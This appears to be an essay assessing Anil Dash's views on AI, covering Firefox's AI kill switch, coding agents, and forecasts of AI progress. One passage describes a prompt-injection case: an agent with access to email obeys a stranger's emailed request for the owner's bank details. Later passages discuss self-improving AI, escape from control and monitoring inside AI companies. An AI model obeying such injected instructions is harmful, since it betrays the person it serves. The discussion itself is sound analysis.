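In Manual do Usuário's *Reply to Anil Dash*, Ghedin admitted that he uses generative AI every day but said he doesn't want it built prominently into his browser. He praised Firefox's existing translation system, which runs on the user's own machine, but thought the kind of assistant Mozilla described could only turn into something like Atlas, which Dash himself rejected. He also disliked the comparison with tabs, because tabs keep a reader's attention on web pages while a chatbot takes it away. He thought a better comparison was building Facebook, Twitter and Flickr into a browser in the early 2010s. In his view, Firefox could stand out as the one browser without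 an assistant "nagging me every other minute".

The remark about tabs partly misses Dash's point, which was about protecting other people from a bad browser. But Ghedin found a gap in the plan. Pop-up blocking removed something users hated, whereas an AI assistant adds another way to use something Dash considers risky. The assistant makes people safer only if it replaces a worse product.

Ghedin says he finds AI useful but objects to companies pushing it into products that worked without it. He therefore accepts at least two of the four claims in Dash's essay. He and Dash still disagree about what Mozilla should build, so even wide agreement on the majority view doesn't settle such decisions.

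Another critic, the web-development blog Go Make Things, named Dash and attacked the idea of a safer AI by comparing it to vaping. The blog argues that Americans once thought smoking was inevitable, that indoor bans and advertising laws then helped make it uncool, and that the trend began to reverse when companies sold vapes as a safer alternative. The dispute depends on whether people who take up the safer product would otherwise have used the dangerous one or nothing at all. A more private assistant is probably an improvement for someone already using ChatGPT every day, but it could introduce chatbots to a Firefox user who had never tried one. The history of smoking also supports scolding less than the blog suggests, because the first two steps in its own account are laws.

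Mozilla continued with its AI plans, and in December its new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, drew a second, fiercer wave of criticism when he described an AI future for Firefox. Within days the company promised a single switch to turn off all the new features, according to Techzine's *Mozilla tries to quell turmoil, promises AI ‘kill switch’*. Hidde, a former Mozilla employee, welcomed the switch and thought most of the planned features sensible, but argued that it didn't address the main problem. In Hidde's view, biased AI summaries may still radicalise the people around someone who turns AI off, and that person still depends on an electricity grid that has to supply the data centres. Hidde wanted features that stay off until users choose them, honest warnings about the risks, and plenty of development work on things other than AI.

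Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (2 February 2026) announced that the switch would arrive with Firefox 148 on 24 February. The switch blocks current and future generative AI features and the pop-ups that advertise them, and the setting stays in place after updates. Users can also choose which features to keep, which suits Ghedin because the full block covers both the translation tool he likes and the sidebar chatbot.

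By June, 1% of Firefox users had turned off all the AI features and another 3% had turned off some, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. Dash had correctly predicted that only a tiny percentage would use the switch. Firefox has about 200 million monthly users, so 1% would still be some two million people. The figure is also weak evidence of how many of the rest want AI, because most people never change a browser's settings and many may leave a feature on without using it. Some of the strongest opponents had already switched to versions of Firefox without AI, as Hidde had, so Mozilla couldn't count them.

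Enzor-DeMeo also cited data showing that 83% of the world's population had never used AI. This doesn't contradict Dash, who spoke of hundreds of millions of users, because the remaining 17% comes to well over a billion people.

Complaints from the people Dash had called a tiny percentage did have some effect. Enzor-DeMeo said that the switch was already planned but that he "expedited it, given the community feedback". The complaints didn't stop the AI features, and by June Mozilla was testing Smart Window, which lets users choose between ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and open-source models they host privately, much as Dash had wanted. So a small group can change how a company offers AI, even when the people running it are determined to go ahead. But Mozilla belongs to a non-profit foundation and depends on unusually opinionated users, so the same may not be true of Google, Meta and OpenAI, the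 companies the Hacker News commenter was talking about when he or she said that only the tycoons' wishes matter.

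## Coding agents and Dash's later statements

Dash published his essay shortly before AI coding tools became much better. In February 2026 he told Galaxy Brain that since about November the tools had been succeeding more often than not at self-contained programming tasks. The engineers he spoke for in October had therefore judged weaker tools than the ones they were using by the new year. The year that followed is a fair test of two of the essay's claims, that LLMs are overhyped and that AI is "just tech".

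### How coding agents work

A programmer gives a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, a task and access to her project. The agent writes the code, runs it, reads the errors and makes corrections until the program works. With a chatbot, she would have to copy the code into her project, run it and paste any error messages back into the chat herself.

A coding agent can produce useful code from unreliable output by trying repeatedly. As Dash (2026) wrote in *What do coders do after AI?*, half of the code may be garbage, but it costs so little that the computer can throw it away and write more until something works. If each attempt has an even chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one good program. But the agent also has to identify the good one. If its tests wrongly accept one bad attempt in ten, about 9% of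 the code that passes will be bad. The attempts also aren't really independent, since the same error in interpreting the task may make every attempt fail.

Agents also weaken Dash's objection that an LLM's output varies, which he illustrates with the story of the boss who wants to replace a reliable script with an LLM. An agent can instead write a script that does the same thing every time. The LLM's variability then matters only while someone is building the software, when tests can catch mistakes.

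Dash used OpenClaw, software that lets an agent control a person's computer and accounts, to show how an agent's ability to act also lets it do damage. It can go through someone's Gmail and list the messages they haven't answered. But it takes instructions in plain English, so a stranger could email it asking for the owner's bank details, and Dash said it would comply. He admired the independent programmers behind such tools but was furious that people first used them in what they called "YOLO mode", with no restrictions on the agent. His advice to treat AI like other technology works well here, because limiting what a program can access is an old rule of computer security.

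### Two forecasts

Press coverage of the essay cited two forecasts as signs that AI was overhyped. One came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. In November, The Star called the forecast overenthusiastic salesmanship and said it was "clearly not coming true".

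The six months had run out in September without AI writing 90% of the world's code. As of December 2026, it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei was right about the direction but too early about the industry as a whole, and people who took the missed deadline as proof that his prediction was only a sales pitch would have been badly prepared for the following year.

The percentage is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines and keeps them all, while her agent writes 900 and keeps 90. The agent has written 90% of the code but less than half of the finished program. Even if the agent wrote every line, she would still have to decide what the program should do and check that it does it.

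The other forecast came from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel released on 17 October 2025, the day Dash published his essay. Tangermann quoted him as saying that AI agents "just don't work". Karpathy said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, were bad at operating a computer, and didn't remember what people told them. He thought it would take "about a decade" to work through all these problems.

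Karpathy offered this as a description of the present as well as a forecast, and for coding the description went out of date within months. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. After the interview, Karpathy teased the industry for acting as if teams of independent agents already did all the programming and people were "useless". Agents do now work in large teams, although people still set their goals. His ten-year forecast runs until 2035 and covers the whole list, so he could still be right about the hardest items, such as memory.

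Some of the hype was as empty as Dash thought. In early 2026 Nikita Bier, head of product at the social network X, predicted that within 90 days spam from AI agents would make iMessage, phone calls and Gmail unusable. People still use all three. So "overhyped" was true of only some claims, and in October 2025 it was hard to tell which ones. An engineer could be right that her tools were disappointing and still be wrong to doubt the people who said the tools would soon be good.

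### Dash's reassessment

Dash quickly adjusted his view. On Galaxy Brain, he called coding agents a "real interesting inflection point" and the first advance in a long time that was more than a 2% improvement. He said most of what came before had been "all BS", a harsher judgment of the earlier tools than in his essay, where he had granted that LLMs were useful.

Dash didn't take back his complaint about hype. The host, Charlie Warzel, asked him about a post by the AI executive Matt Shumer, which compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic shut down much of the world. By X's count, the post got more than 83 million views in six days. Dash thought such alarm came partly from real excitement and partly from people promoting themselves to powerful investors. In his view, AI companies also compete for attention by making extreme claims, and they repeat that their products are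 inevitable hoping to make it true. A real advance gives them better material for such claims. This position is more careful than the one in the essay because it allows that the technology has advanced sharply while the people selling it exaggerate.

The interview also complicates what Dash says about forced adoption. He told Warzel that if a company has to force people to use a technology, "there's something off". But he also described influential programmers who felt hooked on coding agents and spoke of "Claude hangovers". Nobody was forcing them, so the tools passed his test. Warzel mentioned the writer Jasmine Sun, who had become absorbed in Claude Code and then realised how many of her problems were "not software shaped". Her experiments delayed her article by a week. Both stories fit Dash's rule about choosing the right tool for the job, but the people in them used the tools willingly,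 unlike the reluctant employee in his essay.

By March he had gone further, writing that LLMs were becoming "software factories" that could produce far more of the routine code businesses need than people can. He divided programmers into two groups. The larger, quieter group took up coding as a stable, well-paid job. The smaller, more visible group, which includes Dash and most start-up founders, codes for love as well as money. Many of them began as children and code on nights and weekends.

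Dash expects the people who wanted a stable job to lose it. Companies can have lower-paid product staff or managers do the work by directing an AI system, and learning another programming language won't help. Those who love the craft may keep their jobs but lose what they loved about them. Dash compares the new role to conducting an orchestra instead of playing the violin. People who cared only about the finished product may find this liberating. But those who spent decades learning to write elegant code feel "a real grief", which he likens, with some hesitation, to the death of a language.

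Dash gives no figures for the size of either group. His prediction of devastating job losses is as much about employers as about software. He acknowledges that many employers use AI as an excuse for cuts they already wanted to make, so it is hard to tell from the layoffs alone how much work the tools have replaced.

He also tries to explain why programmers mostly like LLMs while artists mostly don't. He says LLMs take away "the most soulful human parts" of creative work and leave the drudgery, but do the reverse in coding. He adds that programmers have shared code openly for more than half a century, are used to tools that generate some of it, and have almost no history of organising as workers. Many side with management, he says, because they expect to found companies one day.

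This explains much, but it conflicts with what he says about the craft. For the programmers who are grieving, writing the code was the soulful part. His contrast fits programmers who care mainly about what they are building, and an illustrator who cared only about the finished picture might like LLMs for the same reason. Open sharing doesn't settle the argument about consent, because many programmers released their code under licences that set conditions on its reuse.

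The March post also suggests other reasons for the silence Dash had blamed on fear. If most programmers treat coding as a job and go home at five, they may not blog about AI because they don't blog about work. If many identify with management, some of their public enthusiasm is probably sincere. If Dash belongs to the smaller group, he is likely to hear more from people like himself. That is another reason to doubt that his conversations represent the majority.

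His explanation of the layoffs changed too. In October he emphasised employers' wish to frighten the remaining workers. In March he expected employers to cut jobs because software could do the work, a motive that need not involve intimidation. By November 2026 he had also become less patient with frightened workers. In a post comparing technology executives to the robber barons, Dash told people in the industry who were waiting for a sign to speak up that they were "out of excuses". He warned that everyone would have to pick a side, which fits poorly with his earlier praise for the majority's nuance.

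His complaints about forced adoption and ignored criticism still hold, since better tools don't make a usage target sensible or an objection wrong. He strengthened his claim that LLMs are useful, and in September he observed that some start-ups could now use them to build products so efficiently that the companies needed less money from investors. His claim that AI is "just tech" holds up least well. In March he called this the hardest moment he had ever seen programmers go through, and few of them would be reassured to hear that an ordinary tool had caused it.

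### Is AI still normal?

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory fits the rise of coding agents better than Dash's slogan does. They expected even fast-improving technology to affect the whole economy slowly, which is consistent with upheaval in one profession. One would also expect AI to spread fastest in software, because the people who make the tools are among their first users, a computer can test much of the output, and a mistake in a draft usually hurts nobody. Hospitals have none of these advantages, and the theory would be harder to defend if hospitals, courts and factories reorganised around AI as quickly as programming teams have.

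People who expect AI to automate its own development think this misses the danger. The spread of electric motors depended on thousands of factory owners, but an AI company can use its own systems as soon as they are ready. Unlike electric motors, systems that do AI research well also help design their successors, which do the research better still. *AI 2027* describes such a process, in which the most important changes happen inside one company while the rest of the economy looks much the same. A slow last stage would then not protect anyone from a dangerous system, because the danger would arise before the public had the product.

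AI already does a growing share of research at the leading companies. How much this can speed up research depends on the parts AI can't do. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast. Experiments that need scarce computing power could make up much of that remainder. Those who expect an explosion think AI will shrink it, for example by choosing better experiments, while those who expect slow change think new bottlenecks will keep appearing. The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, such as monitoring, could also work inside an AI company, but only if the company puts them in place before it needs them.

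Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, doubts that the companies will be so careful. He wrote in his resignation post that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Solnit, 2026, *Yes They Want to Kill Us*). He denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that executives and senior researchers choose their words in public "to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

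Coxon's account reverses Dash's claim about silence. Dash heard moderate views in private from people who sounded keen in public, while the people Coxon heard from sounded moderate in public but were privately terrified. Both report conversations that nobody else can check, and both could be right about the people they know. Coxon was in a better position to hear what the builders of the most advanced systems think. He had also just quit his job, which makes it less likely that he was promoting the company, although Solnit notes that some readers suspected a publicity stunt.

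In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Bregman (2026) argues that the critics who called AI a con have been wrong for ten years, that the alarmed forecasters who sounded insane have been right, and that the world is running five months ahead of their scariest predictions. He says he used to believe the critics, expected the bubble to burst, and thought young researchers who worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent.

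That is a serious problem for anyone who said the technology would stop improving. Narayanan, Kapoor and Dash didn't say that, so they belong to neither of Bregman's two groups. People can also be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about whether it will escape control. Still, a good record of predicting AI's abilities is a reason to take someone seriously on the question of control, and it should make Dash's readers more careful about dismissing a prediction because it sounds extreme.

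Dash has become less definite about the risks. In June 2026 he wrote that Trump administration officials with investments in Anthropic's competitors had suspended access to the company's newest product, and that with no "honest broker" involved it was impossible to judge the actual risks. If he can't judge the risks, he is no longer in a position to assure others that AI is just tech.

### A different kind of AI

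Five months before the essay, Dash (2025), in *What Would “Good” AI Look Like?*, listed six features of the kind of AI he wanted:

- training data whose creators had agreed to its use
- no invented facts, or at least clear labels on doubtful ones
- openness about energy use
- open-source code that meets the Open Source Initiative's definition
- control by a community, such as a co-operative or a university
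- access for everyone

Dash called the list partly a thought exercise. On Galaxy Brain he kept the requirements on consent, openness and the environment, and added fair treatment of workers and a promise that the AI would appear only in apps where users had chosen to have it. He suggested a seal of approval for systems that met the standard. He no longer mentioned the requirement that the AI not invent facts, which may be the hardest for an LLM to meet.

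Dash found his first working example in April 2026. *(One) Good AI Is Here* (Dash, 2026) described CorridorKey, made by Niko Pueringer of the video studio Corridor Digital. Film-makers often shoot actors in front of a green screen and then have to separate them from it, sometimes slowly and by hand. Pueringer, who isn't a software developer, used computer graphics to create his own green-screen footage and trained a neural network on it. Professionals who tried an early version told him it often performed about as well as some of the best commercial tools. Pueringer released the code, and within days volunteers had made it easier to use and got it running on ordinary home computers. Two weeks later he announced that he would also release the training footage.

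CorridorKey shows that a small group can build a useful AI tool without taking anyone's work, but it fits Dash's list less well than he suggests. Its licence is meant to stop people from exploiting it commercially without consent, whereas under the Open Source Initiative's definition, people can use a system for any purpose. Dash calls this a "distinction without a difference" because anyone could rebuild the tool from the published material, though a year earlier he had criticised large companies for stretching the word "open". Pueringer also used a commercial AI tool to help write the training software, so CorridorKey depended on one of the products it was supposed to be an alternative to.

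Dash asks why the biggest companies in the world can't behave as well as this small team. One reason is that they are building LLMs, which need vast and varied text. Pueringer could make his own training data because computer graphics gave him the right answer for every frame, but nobody can make the text for an LLM in the same way. CorridorKey is safe partly because it does one job, as Dash points out, but that also means it can't write a program or explain a letter from the tax office. Because it isn't an LLM, it doesn't show whether the harms he objects to are built into LLMs in general, a question he raises in the same post.

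Dash wants many such tools instead of one rival to ChatGPT. In February he compared small, purpose-built LLMs to home-cooked meals and neighbourhood restaurants, and Big AI to fast food. In June he told the Guardian that he imagined "a lot of different little AIs from little responsible players". He suspects that many already exist and that people haven't heard of them because nobody spends billions promoting them, but he named only CorridorKey. On Galaxy Brain, he said he expected OpenAI to survive and that success for the alternatives was "not likely", only possible. He compared this to the time when people thought nobody would use a browser that Microsoft hadn't made.

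Meanwhile, Dash uses the LLMs that are available. In July he released a free file of instructions that helps tools such as Claude write better business documents, for example by checking whether the author has considered the audience. This fits his view that people can use LLMs in moderation while wanting better ones. It also shows how hard the big companies' products are to avoid, even for someone who often criticises them.

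### Why shaming fails

Dash's August post explains why he thinks critics should offer alternatives instead of scolding people. He argues that companies profit as much from embarrassed users as from proud ones, so shame is "already priced in". Plenty of people apologise for being on Facebook but stay on it. In a follow-up that Reece (2026) quoted on his blog, Dash asked "How's that going?" about similar attempts to shame people out of using Instagram and Uber and buying cryptocurrency.

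Dash chose cases where shame failed, but one of them is less clear than he suggests. By his own account, the #DeleteUber campaign frightened the company's leaders, who quickly adapted to the criticism. Customers kept using the app, but the company changed some of its behaviour. On Galaxy Brain he also thought it useful that a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a pro-Trump group had made people reluctant to pay for ChatGPT. His argument is strongest against shaming individual users, and he seems happy for people to stigmatise the companies.

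The case for offering alternatives holds even if AI isn't a normal technology. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, the programmer Cecile (2026) agrees that people can't boycott AI out of existence and tells those who hate it that she is on their side. But she thinks "something very real is coming", and she links those words to the Shumer post that Dash and Warzel discussed as an example of hype. If she is right about the scale of the change, finding something better than scolding is more urgent than Dash's essay implied.

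Dash holds up New York mayor Zohran Mamdani as a model for critics of AI. After the 2024 election, Mamdani went to a part of the Bronx that had swung towards Donald Trump, asked people why, and offered them cheaper rent, buses and childcare without scolding them. Dash wants critics to approach AI users in the same way. But Mamdani had specific policies to offer. Dash writes that what is missing "isn't the alternative" but the willingness to offer it. A film-maker with green-screen footage can take up Dash's offer today. A programmer who wants to stop paying Anthropic for Claude Code would need a coding agent that meets Dash's standards, and the post doesn't name one. In November, Dash was promoting an Al Jazeera interview about whether people can build more ethical AI.
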